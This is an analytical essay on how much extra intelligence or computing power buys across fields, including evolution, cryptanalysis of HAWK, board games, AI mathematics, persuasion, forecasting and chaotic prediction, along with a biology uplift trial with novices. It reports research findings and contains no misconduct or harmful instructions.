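Evolution is more efficient than blind search. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, but selection keeps the variants that did better, so the next mutations start from designs that already work. Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that searched for a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. There are about 10⁴⁰ strings of that length, but the program found the line in 43 generations by breeding each generation from the copy closest to the target. Dawkins warned that the example is misleading because evolution has no distant target. The problem is also unusually easy, since every correct letter helps regardless of the other letters.

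*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee et al., 2014) analyzes how long a population takes to find a useful genetic sequence of length L. On many fitness landscapes the time grows exponentially with L, even if there are many targets and a broad slope leads up to each, because the population must first reach a slope. A random DNA sequence differs from any given target at about three quarters of its positions. If the slope begins only where half the positions are right, a random sequence of 1,000 letters lies on it with a probability below one in 10⁶⁰. The paper also shows that the search takes polynomial time if some process, such as gene duplication, keeps producing starting sequences only a few steps from the target. In effect, the search then exploits the target's similarity to sequences that evolution has already found.

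*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) shows that evolution may not reach a fitness peak quickly even when it has a slope to follow. On some landscapes, an uphill path leads from every point to a single peak, but selection that takes one beneficial mutation at a time can follow an exponentially long path. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can quickly find even a *local* peak, assuming a standard conjecture about computational complexity. An engineer with a computer couldn't either, because the same limit applies to any efficient algorithm. These are worst cases, and the paper leaves open how common they are in nature.

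Alexander Kruel, a critic of arguments for an intelligence explosion, asked in 2011 what evidence shows that intelligent experimentation greatly outperforms evolutionary discovery for the resources it uses. The question is fair because much human invention is itself trial and error. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for improving enzymes by mutating them and selecting the best. When she did this work, chemists could not reliably predict what a given change would do.

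The usual reply is that people achieve in decades what evolution could not in millions of years. The first Moon landing, for example, came 66 years after the first powered flight. An engineer can also redesign a whole engine on paper, whereas in evolution each intermediate form must survive. Selection also accumulates information slowly. In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, an asexual population gains at most about one bit of useful genetic information per generation. Sexual reproduction raises this limit to roughly the square root of the genome's size.

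The comparison should count only the further effort needed for the next discovery, because the brain and the culture behind every engineer already exist. Kruel could object that this leaves out the hundreds of millions of years the brain took to evolve and the effort of building that culture. By this measure, people far outperform evolution where they have a model that predicts what a change will do, and do little better than evolution where they don't. People can also develop such a model later, as they did for proteins. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new ones by computer. The comparison with evolution doesn't show how far a searcher more intelligent than humans would outperform humans.

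### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a competition held by NIST, the US standards institute, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing costs. The researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

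The scheme relies on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a set of vectors that generates a simple grid. The public key gives the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, but not the vectors themselves. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the grid could halve the scheme's security in bits. They had no way to find one, so the scheme stayed safe.

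*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), the technical paper on the attack, identifies the missing symmetry. Earlier attacks relied on complex conjugation, a standard symmetry of the number system behind HAWK. The new attack uses a symmetry that replaces a particular number ζ with −ζ. The corresponding grid symmetry is one of the shortest vectors in a second grid with half as many dimensions, and anyone can compute this second grid from the public key. This reduces the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for one standard size of HAWK and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the largest.

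Anthropic has an interest in the story, but others can check it. The attack recovers real keys for the smallest version of HAWK in a few hours, and *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records that HAWK left the competition on 29 July 2026, the day after the announcement. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the security, but the scheme would lose the efficiency that was its main attraction.

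Before the attack, NIST had written that the known techniques appeared not to apply to HAWK's number system. This accurately reflected what people had found, but they had missed a weakness. HAWK was already known to be structured. Its co-designer Léo Ducas explains in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the team deliberately hid a highly structured lattice for efficiency and knew the risk. He says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and van Gent believes that only one modest step was missing.

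Human mathematicians were close behind. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), dated two days after the announcement, describes a weaker attack found by a different method. For the middle size of HAWK, the best earlier analysis required finding short vectors in 513 dimensions. Their attack reduces this to 385, and Anthropic's to 257. So Mythos may have brought the discovery forward by less than the two years of failed scrutiny suggest. Ducas adds that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction.

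In Anthropic's second result, Mythos used a similar sum to make the best attack on a weakened AES, with seven of its ten rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. By comparison, the new attack on the middle size of HAWK takes about four trillion times less computation than the old one. The cryptographer Matthew Green suggests a reason for the difference in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Public-key schemes such as HAWK need a convenient mathematical object with a hidden way to reverse it, while the designers of ciphers such as AES make them messy on purpose. He doubts that many more hours of raw intelligence would change much for the ciphers.

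Two published successes from one company are a small sample, and they don't show how often such searches fail. But the HAWK case shows that "no structure" can mean "none found yet", and that a more capable searcher may find a way to attack a problem using structure that was already known but hadn't been useful. It gives no reason to expect a shortcut in every hard problem, since AES has been a standard since 2001 and its full version remains unbroken.

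### Gwern's argument about complexity

Some critics of AI risk argue that computational complexity will keep AI weak, because many important problems seem to need exponential time and even a vastly more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, replies that humans face the same limits, so the limits cannot explain why AI should stop near human level.

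He also points out that results about complexity usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which few people need. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million places on Earth that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, but making a program a thousand times faster can matter enormously. In a contest, a small advantage may win almost every time. And an agent that can't solve a problem may be able to replace it with an easier one, such as stealing a key instead of breaking the cipher.

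These replies show that complexity theory alone doesn't rule out powerful AI, but they don't establish how powerful AI will be. If each extra unit of problem size doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger. Approximation doesn't help a codebreaker either, because a message decrypted with a nearly correct key is still noise. Small advantages add up to victory against an opponent, but a researcher who wants to know whether a drug works has no opponent, and she can't always replace her question with an easier one.

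## How much more capability buys in different fields

A more capable problem-solver can do better in fields with structure it can exploit, but the size of the advantage varies enormously between fields. Nobody has a unit of capability that fits both a chess program from 1980 and a language model from 2026, so researchers measure inputs to capability, such as computing power or model size, or compare AI systems with each other or with people.

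### The shape of a returns curve

A *returns curve* plots the results on a task against one of these inputs. On a *linear* curve, equal additions to the input bring equal gains. A burglar searching the silent lock blindly has a 1 per cent chance of opening it if he tries 100 of the 10,000 settings, and a 2 per cent chance if he tries 200. On a *logarithmic* curve, each doubling of the input brings the same gain, so each gain takes more input than the last. If a game allows ten moves at every turn, a program that checks them all needs ten times the computing power to look one move further ahead. On a *threshold* curve, the input makes no difference until it reaches a certain level, and adding more makes no difference after that. A rocket with 90 per cent of the fuel it needs to reach orbit comes back down, just like one with 50 per cent.

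The shape of the returns curve depends on how performance is measured as well as on the task. A sprinter who runs a hundredth of a second faster may win an Olympic final because of it, but the same gain is too small to matter in everyday running.

In chess, a player whose *Elo rating* is d points above the opponent's can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 rating points. The table applies this estimate to a program that starts with the same rating as its opponent.

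| Computing power | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Expected score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

The returns are logarithmic when measured by rating and follow a power law when measured by odds, with each tenfold increase multiplying the odds by four. The gain in expected score shrinks with each further tenfold increase, from 30 points to 14 and then to 4, because nobody can score more than 100 per cent.

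A small advantage in each game becomes a large one over a long match. A program with twice its opponent's computing power has an expected score of only about 60 per cent per game, but if there are no draws, it wins more than four out of five 21-game matches. With ten times its opponent's computing power, it wins practically all of them.

### What computing power has bought

Thompson and colleagues collected decades of data on chess, Go, protein structure prediction, oil exploration and weather forecasting, and fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more rating points, based on 104 observations from 1990 onwards. The gain in chess was almost the same, based on data from 1957 to 2019. The same increase was associated with a gain of 6.7 points out of 100 in predicting the shapes of proteins,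 and of 43 percentage points in the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that struck oil. In weather forecasting, it was associated with temperature errors a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller. Differences in computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance.

The estimates vary in reliability. For proteins, the group reviewed around 200 papers but could work out the computing power of only five systems. For oil, they had planned to study four companies but found usable data only for BP. Drilling also gets harder every year as companies use up the easy sites, so the group first had to remove a trend of 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power rose almost steadily over time, which makes its effect difficult to separate from that trend. The estimated gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power also can't continue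 for long, because the success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Thompson and colleagues also calculated *elasticities*, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. Their estimates range from 0.02 to 0.11, which they contrast with 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national income. The comparison means little for chess and Go, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would lower the elasticity without changing the predicted result of any game.

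Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on experiments within each field, such as running the same forecasting model for longer, to show that computing power causes the improvement. These experiments are good evidence that more computing power helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 88 per cent of the progress in chess, as the regression estimates. The group also mentions a study which found that a modern chess program on an ordinary PC from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat him, examined 200 million positions a second. Algorithms and computers improved over the same decades, so a regression on the historical data attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to computing power.

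### Board games under controlled conditions

Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed avoid this problem. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of learning a game through self-play, and varied only network size, training length and board size, from 3×3 to 9×9.

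On every board, the best networks at each level of computing power played no better than random until that level passed a minimum. Above the minimum, their ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing power until they reached perfect play. Each extra row on the board multiplied the computing power needed to beat random play by about four, and the amount needed for perfect play by about seven. The curves were smooth, with no sudden jump that might have indicated a key insight.

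On the rising part of the curve, a network with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. Jones noticed that a simple model gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. The model gives exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, compared with about 500 in Hex and 242 in the history of chess.

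The players in this model search blindly, since no draw depends on an earlier one. A steady rise in rating with computing power therefore doesn't prove that a program uses that power cleverly. Jones thinks the model's match with Hex may be a coincidence, and showing otherwise would take similar results in other games.

Larger networks sometimes play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) report that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago grows as a power law in both network size and compute. In Checkers and Oware, the same pattern held only up to a certain size, beyond which larger networks were weaker. Neumann and Gros attribute this to the structure of the two games, in which many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so those endings turn up very often in training. The larger networks got better at evaluating them but worse at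 evaluating early positions, which matter more for winning. Oware networks trained with different settings became stronger, which shows that the original networks hadn't reached perfect play.

Ratings that come only from games among related programs could also be misleading. In their earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros recalculated the ratings using only games that involved a solver, a program that works out the best move exactly. The ratings grew with network size at almost the same rate as before.

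### Mathematics: benchmark scores and open problems

The largest recent gain on any of these measures is in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose authors know the answers. The technology reporter henry (2026) writes in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the best AI score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections alone can't explain a change of this size.

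The same model did poorly on a different test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom had picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each system had $300 per problem and no human help, and it had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none. These numbers are too small to show how much better Astra is than the rest.

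The two results are compatible if problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a model solves nearly everything below some level of difficulty and almost nothing above it. If a test's problems are about equally hard, the model's score jumps from near zero to near 100 per cent as its ability passes their level of difficulty, and then stops rising. The jump shows that the model has passed that level, but not by how much.

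The mathematician Terence Tao has said that Erdős's problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. In January 2026 he estimated that AI tools could solve one or two per cent of the open problems with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. The 3 per cent score in the later test was on problems chosen for their difficulty, so it does not mean that AI made almost no progress in the meantime.

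Companies' own announcements suggest much higher returns. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* puts the computing cost at about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. That is $200 per solution, less than the $300 that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed for each attempt. However, OpenAI chose which problems to report after seeing the results, and the $2,000 covers only the successes. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems and failed. Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, point out that such announcements give the number of successes but not the number of attempts.

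It is also hard to tell how much of the success comes from greater capability. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős's about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician soon got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to find the same disproof. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* records something similar for one of the ten August results. So perhaps older models could have solved these problems earlier if somebody had asked them. But the second solver has an advantage, because someone who knows that a conjecture is false won't waste time trying to prove it, and has good reason to keep trying if they know that an AI has already solved the problem.

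Two larger claims followed, and mathematicians are still assessing them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling this question. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes a system of roughly 10,000 AI agents and notes that the institute had not yet accepted the proof. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans". Human researchers had also been getting close, and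 according to Martin Hairer, everybody agreed that this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, all produced by a single model that had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model used an average of three hours of computing per solution found. Zvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that three withdrawals had reduced the total to 719 by 27 October. None of the three had a Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the title claims. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, so if the results hold up, the model succeeded on roughly a tenth to a fifth of the problems. This rate is not comparable with the 3 per cent on the Erdős test, because the problems and the model were different.

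One claimed result is a method for multiplying large matrices in which the work grows as the matrix size to the power 2.25, compared with about 2.37 for the best earlier method. This would be a major advance in theory, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method runs faster, so it has no practical value today.

### Persuasion

Early research suggested that making language models larger would do little to make them more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 messages about American political issues, and tested the messages on about 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Even this advantage seemed to come from basic competence, such as writing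 coherently and staying on topic, and extra size made no clear difference once a model had that competence.

Each participant in that experiment read a single message. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whole conversations and compared AI with people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation on average, and could win up to £1,000.

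Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who were initially opposed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Here too the choice of measure matters, because a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale was enough to move many people past the midpoint.

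In a second study, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Then Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to the length and speed of human messages, and the lead vanished. Without the restriction, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

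The number of fact-checkable claims explains most of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all groups, persuasion rose with the logarithm of this number, for human persuaders as well as AI. The AI gained about four points from tripling its claims, or roughly two and a half per doubling. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total, so the extra points don't necessarily reflect better arguments.

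The study of single messages and the study of conversations are therefore consistent, since neither finds that a more capable model writes much more persuasive sentences. AI out-persuades experts in conversation because it can supply far more material in the same time. Adding more material brings diminishing returns, and at some point people will stop reading.

The gap was larger in a donation experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, competed against 18 professional fundraisers whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

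These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the attitude studies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A lasting advantage of 1.5 points could matter in a close referendum if it changed votes and if the AI reached enough voters. But the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and the participants were volunteers in a paid study, and most voters would not talk to an AI for that long without being paid.

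### Forecasting

In forecasting, even someone who knows everything that can be known in advance can't expect a perfect score. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event's true probability is 55 per cent, a forecaster who says 50 per cent scores 0.25. One who says 55 per cent averages 0.2475, which is only one per cent better and is the best average any forecaster can achieve, however intelligent.

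The same tiny improvement can still be worth a lot of money. If a market offers even odds on such events, the better forecaster can bet a tenth of her money each time. After 1,000 independent bets, ignoring fees, she will typically have about 150 times what she started with. If nobody will take the bets and no decision depends on the forecast, the improvement is worth nothing.

AI has recently caught up with the best human forecasters on standard questions. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had matched *superforecasters*, the most accurate human forecasters, on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial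 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

One tournament is limited evidence, because a season has only so many questions and, when many AI systems enter, one may win partly by luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such wins to exhibition results and explains that "parity" means only that the scores are statistically indistinguishable. The author thinks that AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that it can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. As in persuasion, the advantage seems to come mostly from how much material the system can handle.

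A developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, nearly 16 doublings. This is one of the best results in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary user of such a system could expect. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, gained 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September.

Success on standard forecasting questions may not carry over to the more useful ones. Governments often want *conditional* forecasts, such as what will happen to crime if the police budget falls. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described a test from about a year earlier in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute believed AI had improved since then but still trailed the top superforecasters.

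### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that human limitations matter unusually much in chess, while many other tasks contain error that nobody can remove, and people already perform close to the limit on them.

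The evidence on persuasion weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more than their prediction. World-champion debaters clearly were not close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in a text conversation. Their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests remains untested, because changing one's mind about a policy doesn't go against one's interests, and for most people neither does giving part of a £1 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the AI only tied with the debaters when it had to write at their length and speed, which suggests that experts may be near the limit of what a given number of words can do. But nobody who uses AI to persuade people will slow it down to human speed, and typing speed is the kind of human limitation that Narayanan and Kapoor said was rare.

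The forecasting results contradict the view that AI would stay behind trained people, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that it would not get meaningfully ahead. Parity is consistent with that prediction, and a single tournament win is not enough to refute it. A proper test would compare AI with teams of experts who have their own tools, using only geopolitical questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that some error is irreducible, since no forecaster can have an expected Brier score better than 0.2475 on the 55 per cent event. That limits scores but not the value of a small lead to a trader.

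### Fields compared

An AI system can learn from its mistakes only as fast as they are revealed, so how easily an answer can be checked matters as well as the kind of structure. Forecasting companies have made checking easier by giving their systems only the information available before a past event, comparing the forecast with what happened, and repeating the process with different instructions. A fundraiser can't practise this way on last year's events, because they already know how they turned out.

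| Field | Kind of structure | Cost of checking an answer | Measured returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Exact rules; feedback on unfinished games from evaluating positions | A game against another program, almost free | About 245 Elo points per tenfold computing power (Thompson and colleagues) |
| Hex | The same, on a board of adjustable size | The same | About 500 Elo points per tenfold computing power, up to perfect play (Jones) |
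| Oil exploration | Physical regularity in how waves travel through rock | One well, about $650 million offshore | 43 percentage points per tenfold computing power, from one company (Thompson and colleagues) |
| Protein shapes | Physical regularity; similarity to known proteins | A laboratory measurement | 6.7 points out of 100 per tenfold computing power, from five systems (Thompson and colleagues) |
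| Mathematics | Proofs that split into steps; similarity to known proofs | Computer time for a proof in Lean; much longer for people to understand it | About 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months; 2 of 68 hard open problems (Adamczewski and Bloom) |
| Persuasion | Facts and arguments that work on many people | Conversations with thousands of people, and months to see what lasts | 4.6 points more than elite debaters; 1.5 more than human persuaders after 5 to 10 months (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
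| Forecasting | Similarity to past events | A wait for the event, or a rerun of past questions | Parity with superforecasters on standard questions; one tournament win (Hindustan Times) |

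## Limits that better thinking does not remove

Slow experiments, missing measurements and legal requirements can hold up even a brilliant problem-solver. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and used to work in biology, applies an idea from economics to these limits. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, extra pilots add nothing. Amodei proposes asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, how soon it helps, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

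### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and that it would add very little. He lists five things that would limit it.

*The speed of the outside world* matters because cells, animals and machines run at their own pace. If a project needs six two-month experiments, each building on the last, it takes a year even if the planning takes no time.

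*Missing data* limits what scientists can work out by thinking. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

*Intrinsic complexity* makes some systems unpredictable in practice, and chaotic ones are the clearest case.

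*Constraints from humans* include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators. These constraints limit only an AI that respects them, and Amodei assumes the AI would not want to break laws or harm people.

*Physical laws* make some things impossible. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's computers use far more energy than that per bit erased, so the energy limit will not constrain anybody soon.

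Amodei expects several of these limits to loosen with time. For example, a clever biologist who now has to wait for animal experiments might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made a blunter version of the argument in *Thinkism* (2008). He was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly called the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand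 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the systems they model, but researchers still have to test them against the real systems, which can't be sped up. Kelly (2017) counted intelligence as only one factor in progress.

Kelly is right that thought cannot replace a measurement nobody has made. If two theories predict the same results for every experiment so far, thinking about those results will not show which one is true. But he goes too far in saying that smarter physicists would learn nothing, because existing information often contains more than anyone has noticed, as the attack on HAWK showed.

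Protein folding supports both sides. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict in minutes the shapes of many proteins that a laboratory would need months to measure, which makes that part of the scenario much less fanciful than it was in 2008. However, DeepMind trained the program on more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades.

Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and he gave no figure for how much. His objection therefore works against a transformation overnight and is much weaker against one that takes a year, which leaves room for many experiments that take a week. (Experiments in AI research run on computers, so their waiting times are different again.)

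### Chaos and the range of weather forecasts

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a weather forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.1 °C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2 °C. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. In general,

useful range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error).

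Making the starting error a thousand times smaller allows about ten more doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so adds about 20 days to the forecast range. Making it a thousand times smaller again adds only another 20. Extending the range from ten days to a year would require a starting error more than 10⁵³ times smaller. This is why Amodei expects even an incredibly powerful AI to predict only slightly further ahead in most chaotic systems.

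Better measurements extend real weather forecasts by less than the formula predicts, because errors in small, fast features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems. As the starting error shrinks, the remaining error grows more quickly. If the first tenfold improvement adds four days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches eight days, however good the instruments become. Meteorologists call this the *real butterfly effect*, and they usually put the forecast limit at about two weeks.

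*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learned weather models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Today's models learn from about 40 years of past records, which disproves an older estimate that forecasting from such records would require about 10³⁰ years of them. That estimate was based on searching for a past day almost identical to today, whereas a neural network learns a general rule for how weather develops, so the supposed limit applied to only one method of using the data.

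The models have not shown that the atmosphere is less chaotic. A model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained stayed skilful for 9.1 days, meaning that its predicted departures from normal conditions had a correlation above 0.6 with the actual ones. When they made tiny changes to the starting conditions, its forecasts drifted apart slowly, whereas those of physics-based simulations diverge rapidly at first. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four other skilful machine-learned models similarly fail to reproduce this rapid divergence.

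Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast features. These features still exist in the real atmosphere, but a model can learn their average effect on large weather systems without tracking them, and so avoids the errors they would introduce. In a test on a simple artificial system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than models trained on the full data. The same pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, an established AI model. The version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, and the version that moves ahead one hour at a time for only 2.0.

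A stronger challenge comes from *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), which reports skilful "hindcasts" of past weather to at least 33 days. The method adjusted the starting conditions using the weather that followed. This suggests that much better starting conditions exist, but a forecaster would have to find them in advance. The gains were smaller when a second model used the same adjusted conditions, so part of the adjustment probably corrected flaws in the first model rather than measurement errors.

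Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. Nobody can predict far ahead which way a pencil balanced on its tip will fall, but a machine that measures the tilt many times a second can keep it upright with small pushes. A planner who can keep making corrections may not need a long-range forecast.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Scientific knowledge is also of little use to someone who can't carry out the procedure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with their safety classifiers switched off, while the other could use only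 the internet.

The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind often used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is consistent with chance (P = 0.759).

The trial could also have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results lean towards the AI group. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of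 success on a typical task 1.4-fold, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Helpful advice could prevent failed attempts, but it could not make the cells divide faster.

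This study tested mid-2025 models used by novices. It doesn't show what later models can do, how much AI helps trained biologists, or what an AI could achieve by directing laboratory robots. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

### Needing fewer experiments

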